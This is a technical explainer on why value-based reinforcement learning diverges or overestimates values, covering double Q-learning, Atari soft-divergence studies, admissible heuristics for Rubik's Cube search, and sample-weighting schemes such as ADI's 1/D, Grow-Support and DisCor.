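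A second version of the method, which computes its targets from the real rewards to the end of the run, also diverges, with a different mixture. It doesn't bootstrap, and its samples come from the policy it is learning about, so function approximation is the only part of the triad left. The other cause of the divergence is the greedy policy. If the policy were fixed, the targets wouldn't depend on the weights, and training would reduce a fixed error. With a greedy policy, every change in the weights changes the moves, which changes the targets.

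Fairbank and Alonso then ran TD(0) and TD(1), the version of temporal-difference learning that uses complete totals, on the same problem with a little random noise in the moves. Both methods moved away from the best policy. The weights under TD(0) ended in a repeating cycle, so they didn't converge, but they didn't grow without limit either. Without the noise, both methods settled on a worse policy. These results are experimental, not proven.

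The failure has the same source as the switching policies in Young and Sutton's examples.

### All three parts together don't force divergence

The triad isn't sufficient for divergence either. On the four-square line, suppose a formula with one weight, w, estimates the cost-to-go of square d as wd. The correct weight is 1. For any positive w, the best move is to the left, and the target for square d is 1 + w(d − 1). The gap between target and estimate is 1 − w on every square, so every update moves w toward 1. Training therefore converges whatever proportions it samples the squares in, even though all three parts of the triad are present. When w rises, the target for square d rises by less than the estimate does, because the target depends on the estimate for a square closer to the goal. In the two-state example, the target rises almost twice as fast as the estimate.

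This suggests that a cost-to-go network is at risk of diverging wherever a weight change moves the estimate for one cube more than the estimate for a cube further from the solution. A network that had learned costs exactly proportional to distance would be safe, but early in training nothing makes its estimates change in proportion to distance.

Making the value function more flexible can also turn a divergent example into a convergent one. Van Hasselt and colleagues add one learnable number u to the two-state formula, so that the values become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). Fixing u at 0 gives the original example. When training adjusts both w and u, the values at first appear to diverge, but then fall back and converge to the correct value of 0.

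The average updates show why. With γ = 0.99, equal sampling, small steps, and a start at w = 1 and u = 0, w grows at first. So does u, because raising it also raises the value of state 1 toward its target. As u increases, the ratio of the two values falls from 2 at the start to about 1.02 when u is 48. The target for state 1 is then barely above its estimate, and the downward push from state 2 outweighs the upward push from state 1. By this calculation, w peaks at about 47 and the value of state 2 at about 2,300, before both return to 0. The parameter u settles near 48.

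The added parameter makes the formula nonlinear, since w multiplies u. Nonlinearity thus cures this example, whereas in the spiral it causes the failure.

### From linear formulas to deep networks

For a linear formula, a fixed policy and fixed sampling proportions, the average update has the form Δw = α(b − Aw). The matrix A depends on the features, the proportions and the moves between states, but not on the weights, so calculating it once is enough to tell whether training with small steps converges. In the two-state example, A is a single number, the bracket with its sign reversed. Kang calculates that A is about −0.97 when γ = 0.99 and 99% of the samples come from state 1, so w grows by about 0.97αw per update. Kang also notes that a target network, a delayed copy that supplies the targets, doesn't prevent divergence in this example.

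This analysis also applies to a deep network if only its last layer is trained, because the output is then a weighted sum of fixed features. Kang cites experiments in which Wang and colleagues (2021) found the same instability with features from neural networks.

When every layer learns, the gradients change with the weights, so there is no single matrix to check. Training can be unstable at one point and stable later, as in the example with u. The fixed point is also harder to define. Kang points out that a nonlinear formula may have several best fits to its targets, and that the fitting procedure may stop at a worse one. Guaranteeing convergence then requires assumptions that nobody can check in practice.

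Each divergence proof concerns a particular formula and problem, and none shows that a typical network on a typical task will diverge. Fairbank and Alonso write that, in their experience, neural networks with greedy policies often diverge, but that these cases are harder to analyse and reproduce. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested networks on Atari games and found that value estimates often rose far above any value possible in the game, but never grew without limit.

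## Upward bias from taking the best estimate, and how often deep networks diverge

The two-state example diverges because training samples its states in the wrong proportions. Even when the proportions are right, values can become too high, in tables as well as networks. This happens because the target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often an overestimate.

Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and their estimates are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. The larger of the two is −1 only when both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is +1. The larger estimate therefore averages 0.5, although the best move is worth 0.

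Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias as a prime cause of failure when Q-learning uses a neural network or another approximation instead of a table. They assumed n moves of equal true value, with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is ε/3 for two moves and 0.85ε for 12. The bias is largest when the moves are equally good, and disappears when the best move is better than every other by at least 2ε, because its estimate is then always the highest. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where several directions are often about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

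### The size of the bias on the Rubik's Cube

Suppose a cube's 12 children all have the same true value, and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest of 12 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so each backup, which computes a target from the children's estimates, adds an average of 1.63σ to the value. If the network estimates cost-to-go instead, the target takes the minimum and is too low by the same amount, so in both cases the cube looks closer to the solution than it is.

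Real cubes rarely have 12 equal children. A quarter turn cycles four corner pieces, which is an odd permutation, so it always switches a cube between an even and an odd distance from the solution. Each child is therefore exactly one move closer or one move further away, and the costs of a good child and a bad one differ by 2. All 12 children are equal for a cube at the maximum distance of 26, where every turn leads closer. At the other extreme, a single turn leads closer and the other 11 lead away. The bias per backup, in moves, is:

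| Standard deviation of the errors | All 12 children equally close | One child closer than the other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 1.62 |

If a network's estimates are accurate to half a move, the bias is therefore almost zero in positions where only one turn is good, but large where every turn is good. The bias should matter most far from the solution, because few positions are even further away and more of the turns lead closer.

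The bias also accumulates, since each target includes the bias in the child's estimate plus its own. If every backup lowers the cost by b, the estimate for a cube d moves from the solution is d(1 − b). With σ = 0.1 and 12 equal children at every step, b is 0.163, and a cube 20 moves away appears to be 16.7 moves away. The cubes would still be in the right order, so a program that picks the lowest cost would still choose well. But once b reaches 1, at σ of about 0.61, cubes further away no longer get higher estimates.

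These figures are upper limits, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A network computes all 12 estimates with the same weights, from cubes that share most of their stickers. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias for equal children is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Discounting limits how much bias can accumulate. A bias of b per backup levels off at γb/(1 − γ), or 99b at γ = 0.99. But the closer γ is to 1, the closer together the values of neighbouring states are, so a smaller bias can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The last move is worth 1, and the move before it should be worth γ. If the maximum is biased upward by c, the earlier move's target becomes γ(1 + c). This exceeds 1 when γ is above 1/(1 + c), and the earlier state then looks better than the one next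 to the goal. With five moves to choose from and ε = 0.3, c is 0.2, so learning should fail for any γ above 0.83.

Learning is even harder on long routes. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that on a 60-move route with five choices at each step, ε must stay below 0.0094 for any discount to work, even if only the estimate for the first move has the bias. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle, and learning failed completely with discounts of 0.98 and above. One of the less successful networks often gave values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no value in the task could be above 1. Thrun and Schwartz suggested replacing the discount with a fixed penalty per move, as ADI and DeepCubeA later did.

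### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

The maximum is biased because the same error that makes an action look best also enters its score. In 2010 van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed learning two sets of action values, Q_A and Q_B, from separate experience, where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. To update Q_A, the program picks the best next action according to Q_A but takes that action's value from Q_B:

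a* = argmaxₐ Q_A(s′, a)

y = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*)

Here argmax denotes the action with the highest value. The program chooses at random whether to update Q_A or Q_B, and it swaps their roles when it updates Q_B.

An error in Q_A can still lead to a wrong choice, but it no longer raises the score. If the estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the expected score is the average of the actions' true values, weighted by how often Q_A picks each one. It can't be higher than the best true value, and van Hasselt proved that it is lower whenever Q_A sometimes picks a worse action. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0 and Q_A picks the wrong one 20% of the time, the expected score is 0.8. When all actions are equally good, there is no bias. Van Hasselt also proved that the method converges to the optimal values when they are stored in a table.

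Deep Q-learning usually has a second network already, the delayed copy q′ of the current network q. The deep version of double Q-learning chooses with q and scores with q′:

y = r + γ q′(s′, argmaxₐ q(s′, a))

The copy is an older version of the same network, so the errors of the two are related and some upward bias can remain.

A more cautious version, clipped double Q-learning, trains two value networks and uses the smaller of their estimates:

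y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

The policy supplies the next action a′. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trace this target to TD3, a 2018 method for tasks with continuous actions.

The smaller of two noisy estimates is too low on average. If both have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, and the choice of a′ doesn't depend on those errors, the target is too low by 0.56σ per backup. The shortfall is smaller if the choice favours actions that Q₁ overestimates. With 12 equally good actions, and a′ the one that Q₁ rates highest, it is 0.04σ. The clipped version therefore underestimates most where one action is clearly best, which is where the plain maximum has almost no bias.

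Underestimates do less harm in one respect, because a policy avoids actions that look bad but seeks out overestimated ones, and backups then pass the overestimates on to earlier states. In a task without a discount, though, underestimates still add up. With σ = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.56σ per backup comes to 1.1 moves over a 20-move solution. For costs, the equivalent method takes the larger of the two estimates, which makes the estimated cost too high.

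### How often values become impossible

To measure how often such errors grow out of control, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning program that had learned to play many Atari games, on 57 of those games. They combined four kinds of target, three target lengths (1, 3 or 10 real rewards before the network's estimate), four network sizes and seven ways of choosing which past moves to replay. They ran each of the 336 combinations three times per game, for a total of over 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each.

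The training clips every reward to between −1 and 1 and uses γ = 0.99, so no true value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in absolute value. Van Hasselt and colleagues call it soft divergence when the network gives any action a value above 100 or below −100, whether or not the values keep growing. Many overestimates don't count as soft divergence, because the values a program can realistically achieve are usually far below 100.

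The four targets differ in which network chooses the next action and which one scores it:

| Target | Chooses the action | Scores the action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | delayed copy | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | delayed copy | delayed copy | among the two lowest rates |
| Double Q-learning | current network | delayed copy | about 10% |

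Inverse double Q-learning chooses the action with one network and scores it with another, but the scoring network is still the one being trained. The fall from 61% to 33% therefore suggests that the upward bias from taking the maximum contributes substantially to the impossible values. Scoring with the delayed copy lowers the rate further, so the bias isn't the only cause.

The number of steps in the target made the largest difference. One-step Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs, compared with 21% with ten-step targets, which rely less on the network's own estimates.

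Replaying moves with large errors more often, known as prioritisation, makes training more off-policy. The divergence rate for Q-learning rose from 52% with the weakest prioritisation to 77% with the strongest, and the rate for double Q-learning rose from 2% to 23%. Giving the over-replayed moves less weight in the update lowered the rate by up to 10 percentage points.

Q-learning soft-diverged more often with larger networks (67% of runs) than with small ones (53%). Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that a more flexible network would behave more like a table. Double Q-learning soft-diverged in about 10% of runs at every network size.

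Runs with impossible values usually scored worse. But some Q-learning runs had values of around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, which suggests that the values still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The best-scoring runs used the larger networks, even though these had a higher rate of soft divergence. The best single setting used a large network, plain Q-learning targets with ten-step returns, and no prioritisation.

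No run became unbounded, but a run counted as unbounded only if it produced a number too large for the computer to handle. Values often rose above a million early in training and then typically fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with the extra parameter u. All runs used the Adam optimiser, which probably made unbounded growth less likely because it limits how far a weight can move in one update, however large the error. In the linear examples, the steps grew with the error.

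### Overestimation in recent Atari agents

Overestimation remains common even when values stay within the possible range. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley et al., 2026) reports that a DQN with current standard settings overestimated the rewards it then collected in all 57 games tested. The actions in a state often have nearly equal values, which is when taking the maximum overestimates most. The paper cites an earlier measurement on the game Seaquest, where the average action value was 15 but the best action led the second-best by only 0.04 on average.

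Nagarajan and colleagues reduced the overestimation without changing the target. In their main version, the network produces a number for each action, and a final layer without weights adds the sum of all these numbers to each one. Correcting one action's value then shifts the values of all actions in that state together. The overestimation fell in every game, in some so far that the values became too low. Scores also improved, and the modified DQN matched the ordinary DQN's best result within 40% of the training time. They suggest that spreading each correction over all the actions limits sudden jumps in the highest value, but say they have no full explanation.

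Chen and colleagues argue that the bias from taking the maximum is only one of several instabilities in deep Q-learning and that these reinforce one another. One is a feedback loop that starts with a reward. Most Q-networks compute shared features of the state and then a separate output for each action. If action a earns a reward in state s, training raises Q(s, a). The next state s′ usually looks much like s, so Q(s′, a) rises too. Action a then tends to have the highest value at s′, which raises the next target for Q(s, a). In the simplest case the values stop rising at r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. So the loop alone could raise values to the limit van Hasselt and colleagues used, but not beyond it.

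As evidence, they counted how often the best-looking next action in the game Alien matched the one just taken, and the count was consistently high. But successive frames are so similar that the same action may often be the best one. In a stronger test, they forbade the target from choosing the same action again after a reward. This clearly improved the score in Alien but made little difference in the three other games tested, and sometimes the version without the rule did slightly better. Networks like those of ADI and DeepCubeA have a single value output per state, so they can't have this loop in the same form.

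Another instability comes from noise in the estimates, which can make the program switch to a worse action of similar value and collect worse experience. Chen and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over several networks, and going from 2 to 16 networks generally improved scores in three of the four games. They also describe a third instability, in which a few weights grow much larger than the rest when training reuses the same data many times.

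They combined remedies for all three and tested the result on 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of play in each. Its median score relative to human players was 1.05, compared with 0.92 for BBF, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, but BBF had the higher mean, 2.25 against 1.80. The combination therefore works about as well as BBF, but the separate tests give only mixed support for the individual explanations.

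### Costs that never exceed the true distance

For the cube, taking the minimum should bias the estimated costs downward. Agostinelli and colleagues compared DeepCubeA's estimates with exact distances and found that the network did not overestimate the distance for 66.8% of the cubes. Its average overestimate was 0.24 moves. Errors spread evenly around the true distance would give about 50%, so the estimates lean low, as expected. They do not report how far below the true distance the estimates fell, so the figures don't show how large the bias was.

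Low estimates have an advantage in search. The A* algorithm repeatedly extends the position with the lowest sum of moves so far and estimated moves remaining. If the estimates are admissible, meaning never above the true distance, A* always finds a shortest solution. An overestimate on the shortest route can make it return a longer one. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) prove in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** that if A* may revisit positions when it finds a shorter way to them, its solution exceeds the shortest by at most the largest overestimate along a shortest route.

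The solutions of a given Rubik's Cube all have an even number of quarter turns or all have an odd number, so any solution that isn't shortest is at least 2 moves too long. Plain A* therefore still finds a shortest solution if its overestimates along a shortest route are less than 2 moves. DeepCubeA's overestimates seldom exceeded one move, but it found a shortest solution for only 60.3% of its test cubes. Nearly all its other solutions were 2 moves too long, and a few were 4.

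The search settings probably explain more of this than the network does. To save time and memory, DeepCubeA multiplies the number of moves so far by 0.6, which orders positions the same way as dividing every estimate by 0.6. A correct estimate of 20 moves then counts as 33, an error far larger than the network's own.

Overestimates may matter more when a program uses the network with little search. Agostinelli and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture directly on exact distances. It was more accurate than DeepCubeA on cubes with 20 or more random turns, but a simple greedy search using it solved fewer of the less scrambled cubes. They suspect the network overestimated the distances of those cubes.

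Training can penalise overestimates directly. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to reproduce pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified Rubik's cube that keeps only some of the pieces. Solving the simplified cube never takes more moves than solving the whole one, so these distances are admissible. The network gives a probability to each possible distance, and the loss gives partial credit for distances below the true one but none for those above it. On the database for the eight corner pieces, the network overestimated 3 in 10 million states, or about 26 of the 88 million, compared with 2 in 1,000 for ordinary cross-entropy. The average estimate was the same for both. On a database for seven edge pieces, the rate fell from 1.4% to 0.002%, but the average estimate also fell, from 8.44 to 7.45, against a true average of 8.51.

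Those labels were exact distances and not bootstrapped targets. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, applies the idea to bootstrapping by subtracting a small safety margin ε from every target:

y = max( h₀(s), minₐ [ 1 + J(s′) ] − ε )

Here h₀ is any simple estimate known never to be too high, such as 0 for the cube. If all current estimates are at or below the true costs, the target for a state is at most the larger of h₀ and its true cost minus ε. So if training starts from h₀ and computes every target exactly, no estimate ever exceeds the true cost. The margin ε also accumulates with each move from the goal. With the goal at 0 and Sahay's ε of 0.1, the exact solution for a cube d moves away is 0.9d, so every estimate is 10% too low, but the states are still ranked correctly.

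The proof doesn't fully cover the training, because the network starts from random weights instead of h₀ and fits the targets only approximately. Sahay therefore adds two safeguards. The loss counts an overestimate 100 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. After training, the method measures the largest amount by which any estimate exceeds the scramble depth on a set of test positions, and subtracts that amount from all estimates.

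On the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle small enough to check exactly, the modified target alone kept 91.8% of the estimates at or below the true cost, so it did not guarantee admissible estimates once a network had to fit them. The heavier penalty raised that share to 98.0%, and the final subtraction raised it to 100% on the positions tested.

For the 2×2 cube, Sahay compared the estimates only with the scramble depth. The true distance can be shorter because random turns may partly cancel, so an estimate could pass this check and still be too high. By this measure the cautious network never overestimated, while a network trained with ordinary squared error did so for 24% of cubes. But the ordinary network solved 74% of the cubes within 1,000 search positions, and the cautious one only 58%. The ordinary network's solutions were on average just 0.03% longer than the shortest, so its overestimates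 did little damage in this test. The cautious network's lower estimates did more harm, because A* has to examine more positions when their remaining distances look short.

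## Weighting samples by their distance from the goal

Sahay's safety margin and heavier penalty apply to every state alike. McAleer and colleagues instead made some states count more than others. ADI multiplies the error of each training cube x by

W(x) = 1/D(x)

so an error on a cube scrambled with ten turns counts a tenth as much as the same error on a cube one turn from the solution.

In their 2018 preprint, McAleer and colleagues present the weights as a response to both degenerate solutions and divergence. They report no divergence after adding the weights, but don't say whether the degenerate solutions stopped too. In the 2019 conference version, they report that training often diverged after several rounds without their "state sampling procedure" and never diverged in any test with it. That procedure combines the weights with generating cubes by scrambling the solved one, and they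 don't say whether the diverging runs lacked only the weights. Neither version gives the number of runs or a measured comparison, and they note in the 2019 paper that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

They argue that the correct values are usually smooth and easy for a network to fit, but the values partway through value iteration are not. On a line of 30 squares with all costs starting at zero, five sweeps give the squares nearest the goal values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and every square further out a value of 5. A network fitted to these values will round off the corner where they level off, and the next targets will contain the resulting errors. Targets near the goal are more reliable because they depend on fewer estimates. If the network learns those states first, its targets for more distant states should improve.

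### Grow-Support

McAleer and colleagues took the idea from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Boyan and Moore, 1995), which tested value iteration with several kinds of function approximation on small problems. In one problem, the program moves around a unit square in steps of 0.05, each with a cost of 0.5, and the goal is the top right corner. The true cost-to-go is linear, 20 − 10x − 10y, so both a linear and a quadratic formula can represent it exactly. The linear formula took over 500 rounds to reach it. The quadratic formula fitted each round's targets more closely, but it diverged. Fitting values that were flat in the middle and fell to 0 at the goal made the quadratic curve too low at the opposite corner. The next round's targets then gave a lower cost for moving away from the goal, so the underestimate grew, and the final policy led the wrong way.

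A neural network reached a good policy on this problem but diverged on two harder ones, crossing a square with puddles that carry a penalty and driving a car that has to reverse up one hill to get over another. Boyan and Moore also distinguished divergence from "bad convergence", a degenerate solution in which the targets stop changing but the values and policy are poor.

Their remedy, Grow-Support, trains only on states whose costs it has verified:

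1. Start with a support set that contains only goal states, with cost 0.
2. Fit the formula to the support set.
3. For each sampled state outside the set, try every action and then follow the moves that look best under the current formula. Stop when the program reaches the goal or when the path costs more than the formula predicted plus a small tolerance.
4. If some action led to the goal, add the state to the support set with the cheapest cost found.
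5. Repeat until the set stops growing.

Each label is the cost of a real path, so an error in the formula can affect it only by making the program miss a path or take a longer one. Once a state joins the set, its label never changes. With the quadratic formula on the first problem, the set grew from 4 states to 12 and then to all 256 in three rounds, because the formula extrapolated correctly far beyond the states it had trained on. On the car problem, Grow-Support stopped with 206 of 256 states in the set. The policy was optimal on those 206, and the other 50 lay near a sudden jump in the true cost. Grow-Support reached near-optimal policies for every combination of problem and formula that Boyan and Moore had tested with value iteration.

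ADI keeps Grow-Support's outward order but drops its verification. Every cube is in the training set from the start, with a low weight on distant ones, and all the targets are bootstrapped. This takes far fewer network evaluations, only 12 per target. For a cube 26 moves from the solution, Grow-Support would follow a path of up to 25 moves after each of the 12 possible turns and evaluate 12 children at every step, or about 3,600 evaluations. These would produce no label until the network was good enough to solve such a cube without search.

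### What the weights do to a network with one output

McAleer and colleagues don't give their scramble depths, so suppose ADI uses depths 1 to 30, as its successor DeepCubeA did. Without weights, each depth supplies 1/30 of the training loss, or 3.3%. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/30 add up to 3.995, so weighting raises the share from cubes scrambled with one turn to 1/3.995, or 25%. The share also rises for depths 2 to 7 but falls for deeper ones, reaching 0.8% at depth 30.

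The simplest possible network outputs the same number b for every cube. Real networks are roughly like this at the start of training, when their outputs barely depend on the input. Let p be the share of the loss from cubes one move from the solution, and treat scramble depth as the true distance for now. With the solved cube fixed at 0, those cubes have the target 1 and all others have the target −1 + b. The single number that fits these targets best is their weighted average, so each round of training moves b to

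p + (1 − p)(b − 1)

The fixed point is 2 − 1/p, and each round multiplies the distance to it by 1 − p. Without weights, the fixed point is −28 and the factor is 0.967. With weights, they are −2 and 0.75. The distance takes 21 rounds to halve without weights and 3 with them.

If the solved cube's value is free, it is also b. The target for cubes one move away becomes 1 + b, and each round changes b by 2p − 1, whatever its current value. Starting from b = 0, the four cases develop as follows:

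| Solved cube | Weights | b after 1 round | after 10 | after 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0 | none | −0.9 | −8.1 | −27.1 | −28 |
| fixed at 0 | 1/D | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −2 |
| free | none | −0.9 | −9.3 | −93 | none |
| free | 1/D | −0.5 | −5.0 | −50 | none |

Both limits are wrong, in opposite directions. This network can't tell cubes apart, so it learns the value of a game in which every move lands on a random training cube. Without weights, that game lasts 30 moves on average, longer than any real cube needs, so the limit of −28 is below even the hardest cube's true value of −24. With weights, the game lasts four moves on average, so the limit of −2 is right for a cube four moves from the goal but too high for cubes farther away. The weights therefore speed up learning but also change what a limited network learns, in favour of cubes near the goal.

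If the solved cube's value is free, the weights only slow the drift. The drift would stop if p were exactly one half, but no natural choice of weights gives that. For example, 1/D² raises p to 62%, and b then rises by 0.24 per round. A more flexible network can represent the shifted solutions, c + 2 − d for any c, which match every target exactly. Weights don't affect these solutions because their error is already zero.

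In *Reinforcement Learning to solve Rubik's cube (and other complex problems!)*, an early account of his replication of ADI, Lapan (2019) found that fixing the solved cube's value made a large difference. On the 2×2 cube, the final loss was 0.182 with the published target and 0.015 with a target of zero for the solved cube and the same settings. The second network also solved more cubes and needed fewer search steps. On the 3×3 cube, the change made training much more stable, although the best network still failed on cubes scrambled with more than about 15 turns. Lapan doesn't say whether these runs used the 1/D weights. The results show that the boundary condition matters by itself, and in the calculation above the weights can't replace it.

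### Why the weights should not fall toward the goal

Once the solved cube's value is fixed, the one-number network can't diverge, because 1 − p is always below 1, but a network whose cubes share weights in more complicated ways can still diverge. In the two-state example, divergence depended on how often training sampled the state that supplies the targets. For the cube, the states nearer the solution supply the targets.

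Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof suggests how large their share needs to be. It shows that training with a linear formula converges if a Bellman step can't push two sets of values further apart, when each state's difference is weighted by its share of the training. On a line of 30 squares, with the goal fixed at 0 and a policy that always steps toward it, a Bellman step gives each square the value of the neighbour nearer the goal plus a constant. If two sets of values differ by some amount on square 5, they will differ by that amount on square 6 after the step. Every difference moves one square away from the goal, and the one on square 30 disappears.

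Each difference is therefore weighted afterwards by the share of the next square out. If all squares have equal shares, the total can't grow. With 1/D weights, the total shrinks, because the share of square d + 1 is d/(d + 1) times the share of square d, a factor of at most 29/30. If the shares rise with distance, the total can grow, and the proof no longer applies.

Scrambled cubes follow the same pattern under a policy that undoes the last random turn, because removing the last turn from a scramble of d turns leaves an ordinary scramble of d − 1 turns. If training sampled all cubes evenly instead, one Bellman step could make an error near the solution count about nine times as much. There are 12 cubes one move from the solution, 114 at two moves and 1,068 at three, so at these distances each cube supplies targets to about nine others further out.

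This argument covers only linear formulas and fixed policies. There, an equal share for every depth is already safe, and the 1/D weights only add a margin of safety. The proportions don't explain why ADI diverged without weights, so the cause must be something the argument leaves out, such as the greedy policy, the nonlinear network or the fact that the solved cube's value isn't fixed.

### Weighting by the estimated error of the target

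Scramble depth matters as a proxy for how wrong the target is. Most tasks don't allow starting from the goal and counting moves backwards, so *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) estimates the error of each target during training.

Kumar and colleagues begin with programs that make a single decision and see its true reward. Such a program corrects its own mistakes, because if it overrates an action, it tries that action and the reward lowers the estimate. They call this corrective feedback. With bootstrapped targets, trying the action again may not help, because the target contains the estimate for the next state, which may itself be wrong. On small problems with known true values, they measured the errors in the states the policy visited most. These errors fell until training converged when the labels were true rewards, but rose for long periods with bootstrapped targets.

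A tree with seven states shows how this happens. The program starts at the top, goes left or right at each level, and receives a reward only at the bottom. Every attempt passes through the top state, but if the program chooses at random, only about a quarter pass through any given bottom state. The top state therefore gets the most updates, and its targets depend on the states that get the fewest. The formula also shares weights between states, so these premature updates can spoil values that were already correct. If training starts with the bottom states and works upwards, it needs only a few rounds. ADI's weights produce roughly this order on the cube.

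Kumar and colleagues extend the example to trees with H levels and about 2^H states, using a formula that can represent the true values almost perfectly. If training follows the program's own experience, Q-learning needs at least on the order of γ^(−H) rounds, if it converges at all. With their remedy, the number of rounds is only polynomial in H. The first bound is exponential in H but grows slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99 it doubles every 69 levels, and for a puzzle 26 moves deep it is 1.3. Without a discount it is always 1, so it doesn't imply slow learning on the Rubik's Cube.

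Their method, DisCor, trains a second network, Δ, to estimate the error of each action value. Its target is the current gap between estimate and target, plus the discounted error estimate for the next state:

Δ(s, a) ← | Q(s, a) − y | + γ Δ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that looks best in s′. Each move then gets the weight

w(s, a) ∝ exp( −γ Δ(s′, a′) / τ )

so a move counts less when the estimate in its target is probably wrong. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights fall. The ideal weights in their derivation also contain a factor for the size of the gap after the update, which favours moves where there is something to learn. Nobody can know that gap in advance, so DisCor replaces it with a constant.

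Prioritised replay does nearly the opposite, because it favours large gaps whether or not the targets are right. The four-square line shows the difference. After the first sweep of value iteration, squares 1, 2 and 3 all have the cost 1, and their next targets are 1, 2 and 2. The target for square 3 is wrong, since its true cost is 3. The last three columns give the share of training that each rule would assign, with exact error estimates and γ = τ = 1 for DisCor:

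| Square | Gap between estimate and target | Error in target | 1/D | DisCor | Prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 55% | 42% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 18% | 16% | 50% |

Only square 2 has both a gap and a correct target. DisCor gives it more weight than the 1/D rule does, but both give a large share of the weight to square 1, where there is nothing left to learn. Prioritised replay gives square 1 no weight, but it weights the wrong target as heavily as the correct one. On this line that does no damage, because a value of 2 is still closer to the truth than 1. In a larger problem a wrong target can be worse than the estimate it replaces, which fits van Hasselt and colleagues' finding that stronger prioritisation made impossible values more common.

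DisCor can neglect distant states even more than ADI does. If every backup adds the same error, the error of the targets grows in proportion to distance, and DisCor's weights fall exponentially. With 30 depths and a 25% share for cubes one turn from the goal under both schemes, the ten deepest depths together get 0.3% of the weight under DisCor and 10% under ADI's 1/D weighting. But DisCor's weights even out as the estimates near the goal become accurate, while the 1/D weights stay the same throughout training.

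Kumar and colleagues added DisCor to soft actor-critic, which trains a policy and value networks on stored past moves, and tested the combination on simulated robot arms. On six single tasks it usually learned faster or ended with a higher success rate, while prioritised replay did poorly. When one network learned ten tasks together, the success rate was 50% higher with the weights than without them. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven of the ten tasks, compared with three for ordinary soft actor-critic. On standard control tasks that soft actor-critic already solves, the gain was small. In the small problems, weights computed from the true errors worked better than DisCor's estimates, so having to estimate the errors loses part of the possible benefit.

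The estimator Δ is itself a value network trained on its own predictions, with the gap in place of a reward. The failures that DisCor is meant to prevent can therefore also occur in the network that computes its sample weights.

### Weighting by distance to the end of the episode

Some values matter more than others for choosing well, so accurate targets are also not quite what a program needs. *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a chain of five states. In each of the first three, going left ends the task with a reward of 2, and going right earns 1 and leads to the next state. The fourth state has a single action, which ends the task with a reward of 2. Going right every time earns the most, a total of 5.

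If all estimates start at 0, going left has the larger gap, 2 compared with 1, so prioritised replay concentrates on it. DisCor also concentrates on going left, because its target is exact when the task ends there. The program needs to learn about going right, and both rules slow that down. In the experiment, prioritised replay reduced the gaps faster than plain value iteration, and DisCor gave more accurate values, but both took more rounds to converge.

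Liu and colleagues therefore looked for the weights that minimise regret, the difference between the total reward of the best policy and that of the current one. After some approximations, the weight of a move is a product of factors. It is larger when:

- the current policy makes the move often compared with how often it appears in the stored data;
- the estimate after the update is close to the true value;
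- a large gap to the target remains after the update;
- the policy gives the action a low probability, which applies only when there is a finite list of actions.

The derivation assumes that the program seldom returns to a state it has visited, or does so only after many moves. DisCor uses only the second factor, and prioritised replay uses a version of the third, with the gap computed before the update.

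They built two methods from this result. ReMERN multiplies DisCor's weight by an estimate of the first factor. ReMERT keeps that estimate but replaces the error network with a count of the moves left until the end of the recorded attempt, which they call the distance to end, h. The justification is a bound on the error of an action value that holds with high probability late in training. Apart from a term that vanishes as training goes on, the bound is the average over recorded attempts of

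f(h) (L + c) + γ^(h+1) c, with f(h) = (γ − γ^h) / (1 − γ)

Here L is the average gap in the previous round and c is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause. When γ is close to 1, f(h) is about h − 1, so the bound grows almost linearly with the distance to the end. In a small grid world where Liu and colleagues could compute the true values, the targets were indeed more accurate near the exit.

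This is the closest thing to a theoretical basis for ADI's weights, but it supports giving distant states less weight more than it supports the specific 1/D formula. ReMERT's weight contains the exponential of minus the bound, which falls much faster than 1/D. On the cube, one wrong turn adds two moves to the solution, so c is 2. With γ close to 1 and L = 0, each extra move from the goal then multiplies the weight by about e⁻², or 0.14, and cubes one move from the solution would account for about 86% of the loss. Weights based on an upper bound on the error never overstate a target's reliability, but they can make distant states count for almost nothing.

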